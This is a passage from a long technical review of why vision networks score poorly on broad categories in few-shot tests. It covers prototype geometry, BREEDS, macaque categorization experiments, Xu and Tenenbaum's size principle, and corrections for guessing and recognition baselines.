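½ × 0.25 / √(0.04 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.59

which corresponds to an error of 28%. The other values follow in the same way.

| Predicted error | 1 example | 5 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock and swan (radius 10) | 2.1% | 0.02% | below 0.001% |
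| Clothing and vehicle (radius 20) | 27.8% | 11.7% | 1.5% |

The embeddings of clothing and vehicle are the same in all three columns. Doubling the radius was enough to produce the low one-shot score, but with 50 examples the same readout sorts more than 98% of the images correctly. The low one-shot score alone therefore doesn't show that the network represents the two categories poorly.

The formula is a simplification, and it is least accurate when there is only one training example. Kishida's physics course paper, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, goes through the derivation and lists the terms the formula omits. Two of them shrink with the square of m, and a third depends on how much the two clouds vary in the same directions. At their largest, these terms would raise the one-shot errors in the example to about 9% for the compact pair and 36% for the spread-out pair. The compact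 pair would still have a much lower error, but the exact one-shot figures are unreliable.

The problem is worse when one category is compact and the other is spread out. Suppose the labelled images are one item of clothing (radius 20) and one swan (radius 10), with the centres still 10 units apart. A new item of clothing is typically at a squared distance of 400 + 400 = 800 from the labelled clothing, because both lie about 20 units from their centre. Its squared distance from the labelled swan is only about 400 + 100 + 100 = 600, where the last 100 comes from the distance between the centres. Most clothing is therefore closer to the swan, and the formula predicts that nearly nine in ten items of clothing will be misclassified. With 50 examples of each category, the predicted error for clothing falls to about 2%.

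Sorscher and colleagues found such lopsided errors in a real network. When telling two flowers apart, it classified 87% of prairie gentians correctly but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. The eight abstract categories in the Chen study include bird and clothing, so the same bias could lower that study's scores if clothing varies as much in the embeddings as it did in the students' attribute lists.

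### Predicted and measured errors

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula with ResNet-50, a supervised classifier trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories. They took 500 images from each of 1,000 other ImageNet categories and used a nearest-prototype readout to distinguish every possible pair of categories. The readout was right 92.0% of the time after one example of each category and 98.6% after five. Accuracy was only about 50% to 65% with an untrained network or raw pixels, so training had produced features that worked well for categories outside the training labels.

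They then measured the clouds' geometry and put the values into the formula. The predictions closely matched the measured errors across pairs, even though real clouds have more complicated shapes than stretched balls. The formula also predicted errors for recordings from 168 neurons in a macaque's higher visual cortex. With five examples per object, a readout from these neurons distinguished pairs drawn from 64 objects with an average accuracy of 84%.

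Another of their experiments gives more direct evidence that one image can fail to reveal what the features contain. They converted the names of the new categories into numbers with a language model that had learned which words occur together. They then mapped those numbers into ResNet-50's embedding space with a rotation, shift and rescaling fitted on the 1,000 training categories. Prototypes made from names alone gave 93.4% accuracy, slightly more than prototypes made from one photograph of each category. The name-based prototypes were further from the true centres, but the line between two of them overlapped less with the irrelevant variation. Both methods used the same network, so the extra errors with photographs came from the examples and not from the features.

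However, all 1,000 test categories were narrow ones from the bottom of the ImageNet hierarchy, such as wildebeest. Sorscher and colleagues excluded superordinate categories such as mammal. They also report that the arrangement of the clouds reflected the hierarchy, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that networks lack broad organisation. But the high one-shot scores alone do not show whether a network can generalise from one kind of object to another.

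St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, applied the theory to broader categories. They used fMRI recordings from eight people who had each viewed thousands of everyday scenes, and sorted the scenes into 12 groups such as animal, food, furniture and vehicle. Some groups were very loose, such as "outdoor", which consisted of traffic lights, fire hydrants, stop signs, parking meters and benches. They predicted the five-shot errors very accurately with a version of the formula that has an extra term for directions the two clouds share. This suggests that the theory can work for broad categories, at least in brain recordings and with five examples.

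Sorscher and colleagues point out that high-dimensional clouds make new categories easier to learn from a few examples, whereas earlier work had found that low-dimensional clouds let a network separate a larger number of familiar categories. A network could therefore get better at one task and worse at the other without losing any information about what its images show.

### When a category is several separate clusters

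The theory assumes that a category forms one cloud and that the labelled images are drawn independently from the whole cloud. If a network instead places the Chen study's four kinds of clothing in four tight clusters, the theory has three problems.

If most of the variation in clothing is between kinds, the dimension of the clothing cloud cannot be much above 3, because the centres of four clusters span at most three directions. The clouds that Sorscher and colleagues measured in ResNet-50 had a dimension of about 35. Lowering the dimension in the clothing and vehicle example from 25 to 3 raises the predicted one-shot error from 28% to 41%.

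The formula also converts the signal-to-noise ratio into an error rate by assuming that the sum of many small, independent influences follows a bell curve. With a few tight clusters, whole clusters are misclassified together. If the labelled image is a helmet, the boundary may fall where every helmet is classified correctly and every sock incorrectly, and a labelled sock may do the reverse. The error rate averaged over many draws may still be near the prediction, but no single trial resembles that average. In simulations with simple artificial clouds, Kishida found that the measured errors departed from the short formula when there were many examples, and attributed this to the clouds' limited dimension.

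The third difficulty is that m measures only the number of example images. Fifty photographs drawn from all clothing will include every kind, so their average will be near the centre of the category, whereas the average of fifty photographs of helmets will only be near the centre of the helmets. For a category made of clusters, the number of kinds among the examples can therefore matter more than the number of images.

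Separability is weak evidence that the features contain a broad category. In a space of several hundred dimensions, a flat boundary can split any 30 points in general position into any two groups, even if the groups were chosen at random. The same is true of 30 sufficiently tight clusters. A readout with labelled examples of every kind of object can therefore succeed at "clothing" even if the network does not relate socks to helmets. To show that the features contain the broad category, the readout must also succeed on kinds of object for which it had no labelled examples.

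### Three monkeys and more than ten rules

Monkeys are a useful comparison because they have no words for broad categories. In an experiment published in 2026, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained three adult macaques to sort pictures by rules the monkeys had to work out from rewards. A monkey dragged each picture on a touchscreen to one of two boxes and received juice if the box was correct. The experiment took about 315,000 trials.

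The researchers trained the monkeys on each of the first six rules using 60 to 96 grey pictures with the backgrounds removed. The rules included animate or inanimate, natural or man-made, and tool or electronic device. The monkeys learned each rule within a few days. Their accuracy on the animate or inanimate rule levelled off at around 90%, and they applied that rule to new pictures from the first time they saw them.

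The new pictures in those tests mostly showed familiar kinds of objects, so the researchers set up larger tests of three of the rules using photographs from the THINGS collection. They used 100 photographs per rule for training and showed each of the remaining photographs once.

| Rule | Kinds of object | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 373 | 3,683 |
| Natural or man-made | 230 | 1,915 |
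| Mammal or other animal | 143 | 1,668 |

The monkeys sorted 75% to 93% of the new photographs correctly (guessing would give 50%). They did about as well on kinds of object missing from the 100 training photographs as on kinds included in them, and the difference was not significant in any of the nine comparisons (three monkeys on three rules). However, the monkeys had already practised the same rules on the grey pictures, so they had seen more than 100 examples, and some of the "new" kinds may have been familiar from those pictures.

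A single visual cue does not easily explain these scores. When sorting animate from inanimate, the monkeys got 73% to 88% right on control images such as cartoons and black silhouettes. They scored 81% to 91% when sorting natural from man-made without colour, and 70% to 80% on the mammal task when texture was distorted. But they failed to apply the animate rule to synthetic images that kept only the texture-like features of the originals.

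Two control tasks tested whether the monkeys had just memorised the answers. In the first, the researchers assigned each of 96 pictures to a box at random. The monkeys gradually learned many of the assignments, but much more slowly than they had learned the real rules. In the second, the researchers assigned whole kinds of object at random, so that all apples might go in one box and all horses in the other, with 16 unrelated kinds per box. The monkeys again learned slowly, and did poorly on new pictures of the same kinds.

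The second control is more informative here. A learner that recognised each kind of object but not how the kinds were related would find "apples, bins and horses" as easy as "animals". The monkeys found the real categories much easier, so they must have been helped by what the members of those categories have in common.

They could sort new pictures by whether a scene was indoors or outdoors, and by whether an object was typically bigger or smaller than a chair. But when separating objects associated with fire from those associated with water, such as stoves and bathtubs, they got only 46% to 64% of the new pictures right. They were at chance when separating objects from Eastern and Western culture, such as chopsticks and crowns. By the end of training they had reached 77% and 88% on the training pictures for these two rules, so they had apparently memorised many of the pictures without finding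 the rule. In *Visual Categorization*, a commentary on the experiment, Wang (2026) stresses that performance on unfamiliar cases reveals the rule a learner has acquired.

### Networks on the monkeys' tasks

The researchers gave the same tasks to seven trained networks. They reduced each network's embeddings to 20 summary components, fitted a linear readout on the monkeys' training photographs and tested it on the new ones. Every network scored above 90%, including an early version of DINO, which learned without labels or text. Readouts fitted to simple image statistics, such as colour and local edges, mostly scored around 60%.

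This is the strongest evidence for the view that networks already encode some broad categories. The 100 training photographs for the animate/inanimate task covered at most 100 of the 373 kinds of object. A network that recognised those kinds perfectly and guessed on the rest would have scored about 63%. To score above 90%, the networks needed a boundary that also held for kinds without a labelled example. They had seen many of these kinds during their original training, but the same is true of the networks in one-shot tests.

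The networks trained on images alone also had trouble with the rules that the monkeys failed to learn. They scored 53% to 75% on the fire or water rule and 46% to 60% on the Eastern or Western culture rule. CLIP, which was trained on images with text, did better than chance on both. People were nearly perfect on every rule and usually worked it out within a few dozen trials.

The researchers then compared which images each monkey, person and network found hard. The monkeys' pattern most resembled that of the image-only networks, while people's most resembled that of CLIP and SigLIP2, a more recent model that also learned from images and text. This fits the idea that photographs contain enough information for some broad categories, such as animals, but that others depend on knowledge photographs do not supply. However, CLIP and SigLIP2 also learned from far more images than the other networks,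 so the result does not prove that language makes the difference.

The researchers write that their tests cannot show whether a monkey is aware of a concept such as "animate", and that there is no agreed definition of an object concept. A monkey or a readout can correctly separate mammals from other animals without knowing anything else about mammals. The results support the narrower claim that many broad categories are present in the visual features and that a learner can find them from about a hundred varied examples.

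### Unseen kinds in the BREEDS benchmark

Results from another test fit this claim less well. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) tested whether a network that had learned "dog" from poodles and terriers would recognise a dalmatian as a dog. They grouped ImageNet's narrow categories into broad classes, then randomly split the categories in each class into two halves. They trained networks on the first half, using only the broad labels, and tested them on new photographs from both halves.

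WordNet's original hierarchy was not suitable for this. For example, it groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", and it has 25 times as many entries under dog as under cat. Santurkar and colleagues edited the hierarchy by hand, grouping things by appearance instead of function and placing equally specific categories at the same depth. Members of a broad class in BREEDS therefore look more alike than members of many WordNet categories do, which should make the test easier.

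The researchers built four tasks and trained ResNet-50 from scratch on each. The table gives its scores. The last column shows its accuracy on the unseen kinds after the researchers retrained only its final layer, a linear readout, on labelled photographs of those kinds.

| Task | Narrow categories per class | Kinds seen in training | Unseen kinds | Unseen kinds, readout retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
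| 13 broad classes, such as mammal and garment | 20 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| 30 classes, such as fruit and carnivore | 8 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| 17 classes of living thing, such as bear | 4 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| 26 classes of non-living thing, such as hat | 4 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 points on the unseen kinds, even though the network had learned each class from many photographs. Too few examples might explain such a drop in a one-shot test, but not here. However, in the two tasks with four narrow categories per class, the network had learned each class from only two kinds, so its training images had little variety.

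People coped much better with unseen kinds. Crowd workers saw 20 photographs from each of two unnamed groups and sorted 12 new ones into the groups. Their accuracy dropped only slightly when the new photographs showed kinds missing from the examples, and on two of the four tasks the drop was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network was more accurate than people on the kinds it had seen but less accurate on unseen ones.

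Retraining only the final layer raised accuracy on the unseen kinds by 17 to 35 points, which supports the view that the features are better than the scores suggest. The features already contained much of the information needed to classify those kinds. But the new final layer was trained on labelled photographs of every kind in the test, so it could have learned a separate region of feature space for each new kind of hat, without using anything that hats have in common.

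Accuracy on the unseen kinds fell further when Santurkar and colleagues chose the halves so that the unseen kinds came from different branches of the hierarchy than the seen ones. After they retrained the final layer, accuracy on the unseen kinds was about the same however they had made the split. One would expect this if the original boundary fitted the particular kinds in the training set and held only for their close relatives.

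The networks in BREEDS learned all their features from the first half of the categories, so a sock in the second half was new to the whole network. In most one-shot tests, the object is new only to the readout. Some of the loss of accuracy in BREEDS therefore occurs because the networks lack features that their training did not require. The scores also come from networks that were standard in 2020. Muttenthaler and colleagues have since reported higher BREEDS scores for models they retrained on human judgments.

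### Spread-out categories and missing organisation

The geometric account explains why a network can learn the category "sock" well from one example but learn "clothing" badly. It is also consistent with the large classifiers' poor performance on coarse odd-one-out triplets, because those choices depend on whole embeddings, in which a few informative directions have little effect.

This view explains the DINOv2 results less well, because a larger network helped only on narrow categories. The point clouds for narrow categories such as sock and swan must have become easier to separate, while those for broad categories such as clothing and vehicle did not. The theory can describe this change but does not explain it, whereas the argument about what training rewards does.

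The two views are close here, because a broad category whose members are spread widely compared with its distance from other categories is also one that the network has organised poorly, at least as measured by distance. They differ on whether a boundary that takes a hundred varied examples to find counts as already present in the network.

The answer may also differ between categories. For animals and mammals, the results from the monkeys' tasks are good evidence that networks have a usable boundary. The evidence is much weaker for clothing and equipment, which people group largely by use. The failures on fire and water show that a meaningful category need not have a visual boundary. A more direct test would give the readout many photographs of hats and helmets and then test it on socks. Accuracy on socks should rise as the readout receives more kinds of clothing if the features contain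 clothing as a category, but stay near chance if they contain only separate clusters.

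## The view that one example cannot say which category is meant

A readout trained on hats and helmets and then tested on socks may fail because the training examples leave the label ambiguous. A learner that has seen the label "clothing" applied only to hats and helmets could reasonably take it to mean headgear and exclude socks, even if it represents both hats and socks as clothing.

A single labelled image of a dalmatian fits the categories dalmatian, dog, animal and living thing equally well. Even a model with features that separate animals from everything else cannot determine from that image whether the experimenter means "animal". On this view, a model may score low on a broad category in a one-shot test because it reasonably picked a narrower one.

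*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007) gives the best-known account of how people make this choice. Xu and Tenenbaum studied how people work out what a new word means from a few of the objects it names, which is the same problem with a word in place of a category label.

### The size principle

The account uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of them a category that the label could mean. For kinds of object the hypotheses are nested, so that every dalmatian is a dog and every dog an animal. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability p(h), which reflects how natural a meaning it seems before any examples arrive. After n examples, the probability of h is proportional to

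p(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

where |h| is the size of the category. A hypothesis that leaves out any of the examples drops to zero.

The factor (1/|h|)ⁿ is the size principle. If someone draws n examples at random from a category with |h| members, each member has a 1/|h| chance on every draw, and these chances multiply. The examples are therefore more probable under a small category than under a larger one that also contains them, and the ratio of the two probabilities grows quickly with n. For example, three dalmatians in a row would be unlikely if the label meant any dog.

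The number of dogs is unknown, so Xu and Tenenbaum measured a category's size by how much its members differ from one another. The relative sizes and priors in this example are invented. The prior for "dog" is high because people usually name things at the basic level.

| Hypothesis | Size | Prior | After one dalmatian | After three dalmatians | After a dalmatian, a cat and a horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
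| Dalmatian | 1 | 10% | 38.1% | 91.4% | 0% |
| Dog | 4 | 60% | 57.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Animal | 20 | 20% | 3.8% | 0.02% | 94.1% |
| Living thing | 40 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.001% | 5.9% |

For one dalmatian, the products are 0.1 × 1/1 = 0.1, 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15, 0.2 × 1/20 = 0.01 and 0.1 × 1/40 = 0.0025. Dividing each product by the total, 0.2625, gives the percentages. For three examples, the fractions are cubed, so the product for "dog" is 0.6 × 1/64.

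To find the probability that the label applies to a new object, the learner adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses that contain the object. After one dalmatian, this gives 62% for a poodle, 4.8% for a cat and 1% for an oak tree. After three dalmatians, the probability falls to 8.6% for the poodle and 0.02% for the cat. If the examples are instead a dalmatian, a cat and a horse, the label is certain to apply to every animal and has a 5.9% probability of applying to the oak tree.

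The second and third dalmatians strengthen the evidence for "dalmatian" over "dog", although they rule out no further hypotheses. The size principle favours "dalmatian" by 4 to 1 after one example and by 64 to 1 after three. In the mixed set, the cat and the horse rule out both "dalmatian" and "dog", and the size principle then favours "animal" over "living thing" by 8 to 1.

All this assumes that the examples are a random sample of the category, and people seem to notice when the sample isn't random. Xu and Tenenbaum describe an experiment in which a teacher named three very similar objects for some learners. Other learners saw the teacher name one object and then picked two more examples themselves, and children got a sticker if both were right. These learners naturally picked similar objects, so the two groups ended up with essentially the same three examples, but only the first group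 took the word in its narrow sense.

The same point applies to the test with hats and helmets. A learner that knew the experimenter had deliberately withheld the socks would have no reason to settle on "headgear", but an ordinary readout does not account for how the experimenter chose its examples.

### Learning what a "fep" is

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the account on 22 students, who helped a puppet that spoke a foreign language. The students saw one or three photographs of things the puppet called, say, "feps", and picked out the other feps from 24 more photographs. The single example was a dalmatian, a green pepper or a yellow truck. The sets of three added two objects from the same subordinate, basic or superordinate category. For the dalmatian, the 24 photographs included two other dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals, and the rest showed vegetables and vehicles.

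Two further experiments tested children aged three and four with toys. In the second, an experimenter held up ten toys one by one and asked 36 children "Is this a fep?" The table compares those children with the students. Its labels use the animals as an example, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles. The children saw terriers instead of dalmatians.

| Examples of a "fep" | Students: other dogs | Students: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
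|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dalmatian | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dalmatians | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The students had the category "animal" and used it readily after seeing three kinds of animal. After seeing one dalmatian, they extended the word to only 9% of the other animals. Someone who looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that they could not generalise from a dog to a cat.

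The children also narrowed the word's meaning after seeing three similar toys. For the children who saw only one toy, the experimenter named it three times, so both groups heard the word equally often. The children must therefore have been tracking how many different things had the name, not just how often they heard it.

To compare the students' choices with the theory, Xu and Tenenbaum built a tree of nested categories from the students' ratings of how similar the objects were. The model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the students' choices, and at 0.99 when the model gave the basic categories (dog, pepper and truck) a tenfold higher prior. The extra weight did not improve the fit to the children's choices (0.91 without it and 0.89 with it), which suggests that adults have learned to expect basic-level names and small children have not. The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it appears,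 because the correlations rest on about a dozen averages and Xu and Tenenbaum chose the tenfold weight to fit the data.

Xu and Tenenbaum also tried two simpler models that compared each new object with the examples, one by average similarity and the other by similarity to the closest example. Both produced a reasonable gradient of generalization after one example, but neither narrowed its generalization enough after three dalmatians. Nearest-prototype classification has the same limitation, because the average of three dalmatians is close to a single dalmatian.

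The account assumes that the learner already has the hierarchy of categories. A learner without "animal" among its hypotheses could not infer that category from any number of examples. It explains how someone chooses between levels of the hierarchy, but doesn't establish whether a vision model has those levels.

### From photographs to a level in the hierarchy

Xu and Tenenbaum's model received objects that somebody had already identified. In 2013, Jia, Abbott and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to photographs in *Visual Concept Learning*.

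Their system used a classifier to sort each photograph into one of 1,000 narrow ImageNet categories. The classifier was right only 41% of the time, so the system used a table of the classifier's usual mistakes to spread the probability over the categories the photograph might show. Every category in the ImageNet hierarchy, broad or narrow, was then a hypothesis, and its size was the number of narrow categories beneath it. The prior gave more weight to categories of moderate size, which people also tend to favour.

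For comparison, Jia and colleagues showed online workers five photographs from an unnamed category and asked whether each of twenty others belonged to it. They made 4,000 such sets at four levels of generality, for example dalmatian, domestic dog, animal and organism, and five people judged each set. At the broader levels, each example showed a different kind of thing, and the new photographs showed other kinds wherever possible. People therefore often had to generalise to kinds that none of the examples showed, as a model does with the helmet and the sock.

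The scores below measure agreement with the workers. Each system could be made stricter or more lenient, and Jia and colleagues scored it at the setting where two percentages were equal: the share of photographs accepted by the system that the workers also accepted, and the share of photographs accepted by the workers that the system also accepted.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the closest example, using simple image features | 35.6% |
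| Similarity to the closest example, using classifier outputs | 56.1% |
| Similarity to all five examples combined, using classifier outputs | 56.8% |
| Bayesian inference, using classifier outputs | 67.0% |
| Bayesian inference, using the true narrow labels | 72.7% |
| One person compared with the other four | 75.5% |

With the same classifier, inference scored ten points higher than the best similarity method. Replacing that mediocre classifier with perfect recognition added less than six more points. The similarity method's main fault was that it generalised about as widely from five dalmatians as from five different animals.

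Access to the hierarchy, which the similarity methods lacked, was not enough on its own to produce the gain. Jia and colleagues also tried a method that searched the hierarchy without the size principle, looking for a category specific enough to be informative and broad enough to be safe. It scored 52.7%, below two of the similarity methods.

Jia and colleagues found that people became gradually less willing to accept photographs the further these were from the examples, and sometimes accepted photographs outside the official ImageNet category. This pattern differed from that of a hypothetical classifier that accepted exactly the photographs in the category the examples came from. An answer that counts as wrong under WordNet may therefore be one that many people would give.

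The system always had five examples, and for broad categories these were varied, which makes the level of the category easiest to infer. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what any method could do with one example. The system also took its hierarchy from ImageNet, so its success is no evidence that the classifier had learned a hierarchy.

### One unfamiliar object

Dogs and helmets belong to categories that people already know. To find out what people do without that knowledge, psychologists use invented objects.

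Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming (2019), in *One-shot categorization of novel object classes in humans*, collected judgments from 500 people on 20 invented classes, giving them either 1 or 16 objects from a class for comparison. They then tried to predict the judgments with AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and with a model that combined over 100 measurements of shape. Both models matched people without any adjustment when there were 16 objects, but with one object they did so only if the researchers weighted the features differently for each object. The researchers concluded that people faced with a single object actively look for what is distinctive about it. A readout on fixed embeddings has no comparable step and can only use the ways in which its few labelled images happen to differ.

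In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022) showed 17 people eight invented shapes, one at a time, and asked them to draw twelve new objects of the same kind as each shape without copying it. This produced 1,632 drawings. When other people compared some of these drawings with deliberate copies, they judged the deliberate copy to be more copy-like 95% of the time.

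Fifteen more people then sorted 320 of the drawings into eight categories, with the original shapes as the only examples. This was in effect an eight-way one-shot test. They got 86% right, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing, and still got 79% right on the quarter of the drawings that looked least like the originals.

They relied heavily on single parts, such as a spike or a twirl. When the researchers replaced a drawing's most distinctive part with the most distinctive part of another category's original shape, only 32% of answers still matched the drawing's own category. Replacing the least distinctive part lowered the figure only to 69%.

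The researchers had drawn the original shapes by hand and given some of them conspicuous parts, which probably made the categories easier to agree on. Tiedemann's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Shape on Human Categorization*, explains a more general worry about sorting tasks. When all the options are on display, people can compare objects with one another without forming a category. Drawing avoids this problem, but a one-shot test of a vision model does not. An infant study, *Perception of an object’s global shape is best described by a model*, raises a similar doubt, because infants who group objects after seeing just one may have learned a category or only noticed a resemblance.

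These experiments show that people are good at choosing which features of an unfamiliar object matter. They do not show that people can tell how broad a category is meant, because each category was a single family of shapes with no broader or narrower alternative. They also did not test categories whose members have no distinctive shape feature in common, such as one that includes both a sock and a football helmet.

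*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. Both learned invented categories defined by size, shape or surface pattern. For each category they saw six pairs of objects, with labels on one, three or all six pairs. The children heard either "These are both modis" or "Only this is a modi". In the easier categories, such as those in the table, the objects were paired so that the defining feature stood out.

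| Defining feature | Children, 1 labelled pair | Children, 6 labelled pairs | Network, 1 labelled pair | Network, 6 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Shape | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Pattern | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |

With one labelled pair, the children did far better than the network on shape and much worse on size. In Xu and Tenenbaum's terms, the children had a strong prior that names go with shape. Across the easy and hard categories together, extra labels did not reliably improve the children's performance. A learner's one-shot score can therefore depend on whether the experimenter happened to choose the kind of category the learner expects.

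The comparison between the network and the children was not entirely even. For unlabelled pairs, the network received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the children just heard "Look at these!" The children's score also counted only the category members they found, so a child who picked every object would have scored 100%.

In Qiu and Leong's study, the children given three labelled pairs did better when more of the labels were of the "both" kind. With one labelled pair, they tended to do better when the label was "only this", but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.074). Knowing what a label excludes may therefore be most useful when a learner knows almost nothing else.

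### What the other examples rule out

In an N-way test, every example comes with examples of the other categories, which narrow what its label can mean. If the labelled images are a helmet for clothing and a truck for vehicle, the helmet's label cannot mean "man-made thing", because that would include the truck. In Xu and Tenenbaum's account, such a hypothesis has a probability of zero because it contains a counterexample. In the concrete version of the test by Chen and colleagues, the labelled owl and duck likewise rule out "bird" as the meaning of the swan's label.

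Counterexamples can only eliminate hypotheses that are too broad, however. The truck does not rule out "helmet" or "headgear", and the size principle favours exactly these narrow meanings. Suppose that helmet, headgear and clothing have relative sizes of 1, 4 and 20 and equal priors. After one labelled helmet, the probability that the label means clothing is

(1/20) / (1 + 1/4 + 1/20) = 3.8%

If the question were simply whether a sock belongs with the helmet, the learner should answer no.

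But the test only offers a choice between the helmet and the truck, and the truck is a much worse match for the sock. It is hard to think of a natural category that contains trucks and socks but not helmets. The learner should therefore put the sock with the helmet, even though it assigns a low probability to "clothing" as the meaning of the label. It does not have to decide how broad the category is. When the choice is between clothing and vehicles, then, an ambiguous label does not explain why a model puts the sock with the truck. The cause must lie in the model's features or in the readout.

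The forced choice also makes a correct answer less informative. A helmet is both a piece of clothing and a protective covering, and the truck rules out neither meaning. A learner that had not decided between them would still put socks with the helmet in a test of clothing and umbrellas with the helmet in a test of protective coverings, so it could score 100% on either test.

The reply fails when both meanings compete in the same trial. Suppose that a sock is the example of clothing, an umbrella is the example of protective covering, and the image to sort shows a helmet. The sock's label could mean sock, hosiery or clothing, which are categories of size 1, 4 and 20. The umbrella's label could mean umbrella, rain gear or protective covering, which are categories of size 1, 4 and 40. With equal priors again, the helmet has a 3.8% chance of belonging with the sock and a 2.0% chance of belonging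 with the umbrella. The learner prefers clothing by about two to one only because clothing is the smaller category in this example, and swapping the sizes of clothing and protective covering would reverse the preference.

A second example of clothing, such as a hat with the same label as the sock, would rule out "sock" and "hosiery", leaving clothing as the only meaning on the list. Adding a truck or a swan to the trial would not help, because neither shows how to classify a helmet.

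Most choices in the eight-way Chen test are between categories as distinct as clothing and vehicle, but a few are between categories that overlap, as clothing and protective covering do. A football helmet could be grouped with a sock as something to wear or with a bowling ball as sports gear. If the bowling ball is the example of equipment and a microwave is the example of home appliance, many people would group the videocassette recorder with the microwave, which the test counts as an error. Without a human score on the test, nobody can say how much such cases lower scores. However, they can involve only a few of the 29 kinds of object, since for others, such as an owl or an airliner, the eight labelled images leave only one sensible answer.

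## How much of a score comes from the design of the test

A network may match an owl to a labelled swan because it represents both as birds, or by guessing, which is right one time in eight when there are eight categories. Many other answers are right only because the labelled image and the test image show the same kind of object. Chen and colleagues' abstract scores combine all three kinds of correct answer, in proportions that depend on the number of categories and the number of kinds of object in each.

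### Correcting for guessing

Guessing earns 2% with 50 categories, 12.5% with eight and 50% with two, so a score of 60% would be good in the first case and poor in the last. The usual correction is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect score.

| | 50 concrete categories | Corrected | 8 abstract categories | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
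| DINOv2, 22 million parameters | 74.94% | 74.4% | 54.37% | 47.9% |
| DINOv2, 304 million parameters | 85.87% | 85.6% | 52.82% | 46.1% |

The correction widens the gap between the levels from 21 to 27 points for the smaller network and from 33 to nearly 40 for the larger one.

Even corrected scores are not fully comparable, because every extra category adds an opportunity for error. Suppose a network prefers the right category to any particular wrong one 95% of the time, and these comparisons are independent. It would score 95% with two categories (90% after correction), 70% with eight (66%) and 8% with fifty (6%). Real comparisons are not independent, but more options still make a test harder. A concrete test with only eight categories would therefore probably show an even wider gap.

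Unequal category sizes also affect the scores. Of the 50 kinds of object, 35 are non-living. If every kind had the same number of photographs, a readout that labelled every photograph "non-living thing" would score 70%, and one that labelled every photograph "living thing" would score 30%, although neither distinguishes the two categories. Averaging the accuracies for the two categories gives both readouts 50%. Chen and colleagues report plain accuracy over all the test photographs.

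### What recognition alone would earn

The recognition-only baseline is the expected score of a network that recognises every kind of object perfectly but guesses when it has no example of that kind. Chen and colleagues do not report this baseline. The calculation here uses their category lists and assumes equal numbers of photographs per kind. With N categories and M kinds of object, the labelled images cover N of the kinds, so

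baseline = N/M + (1 − N/M) × 1/N

For the eight abstract categories, this is 8/29 + (21/29)(1/8) = 36.6%.

| Categories | Kinds of object | Guessing | Recognition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (living, non-living) | 50 | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| 4 | 48 | 25.0% | 31.3% |
| 6 | 50 | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| 8 | 29 | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| 9 | 47 | 11.1% | 28.1% |
| 50 (concrete) | 50 | 2.0% | 100% |

Recognition alone could earn a perfect score on the concrete test, and the two DINOv2 networks scored 14 and 25 points below that. On the eight abstract categories, they scored 16 and 18 points above the baseline. Recognition matters less on the living/non-living test, where it adds only two points to the score expected from guessing.

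The largest kind has more than seven times as many photographs as the smallest. Kinds with more photographs supply the example more often and make up more of the test, which raises the baseline. If the standard deviation of the counts is 40% of their mean, the eight-way baseline is roughly 40%, and the surplus shrinks to between 12 and 14 points.

If the counts are equal, the surplus implies that the networks did better than guessing on kinds without an example. If they made no errors on kinds with an example, the smaller network classified 37% of the photographs of kinds without one correctly, and the larger network 35%. If they recognised kinds with an example only as well as in the harder 50-way test, these figures rise to 47% and 40%. All four figures are far above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the networks did generalise to some extent.

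They may have done so through visual resemblance, since a duck looks like a swan and a goat looks somewhat like a llama. A network could sort all nine kinds of animal correctly and recognise any object with an example, but guess among the five object categories for the rest. It would correctly sort the eight kinds with an example, the six remaining animals and a fifth of the 15 remaining objects, scoring (8 + 6 + 3)/29 = 59%. This is higher than either DINOv2 score, even though the network has not learned what makes something clothing, a vehicle or equipment. To rule out such a network, Chen and colleagues would have to report results for each category separately, and separate the kinds with an example from those without.

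The larger network's concrete score was 11 points higher, but better recognition directly helps with only the 28% of abstract test photographs whose kind has an example. An 11-point gain on those would raise the abstract score by just three points. The score instead fell by about one and a half. The larger network therefore probably scored about two to six points lower on kinds without an example. This supports the claim that recognition can improve without grouping improving, but the effect is smaller than the concrete and abstract scores alone suggest.

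### Three kinds of headgear and a sock

The clothing category consists of a cowboy hat, a dress hat, a football helmet and a sock. A network that grouped headgear by shape, but never connected it with socks, would get three of the four kinds right whenever the example was headgear. It would get only socks right when the example was a sock. Its average score on clothing would be 62.5%, even though it had no category broader than headgear.

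Equipment has the opposite problem, because an iPod, a bowling ball and a videocassette recorder share no obvious visible feature. But only two of these three kinds have no example in any trial, and those two make up 7% of the photographs, so errors such as putting the recorder with the microwave can explain only a small part of the low scores.

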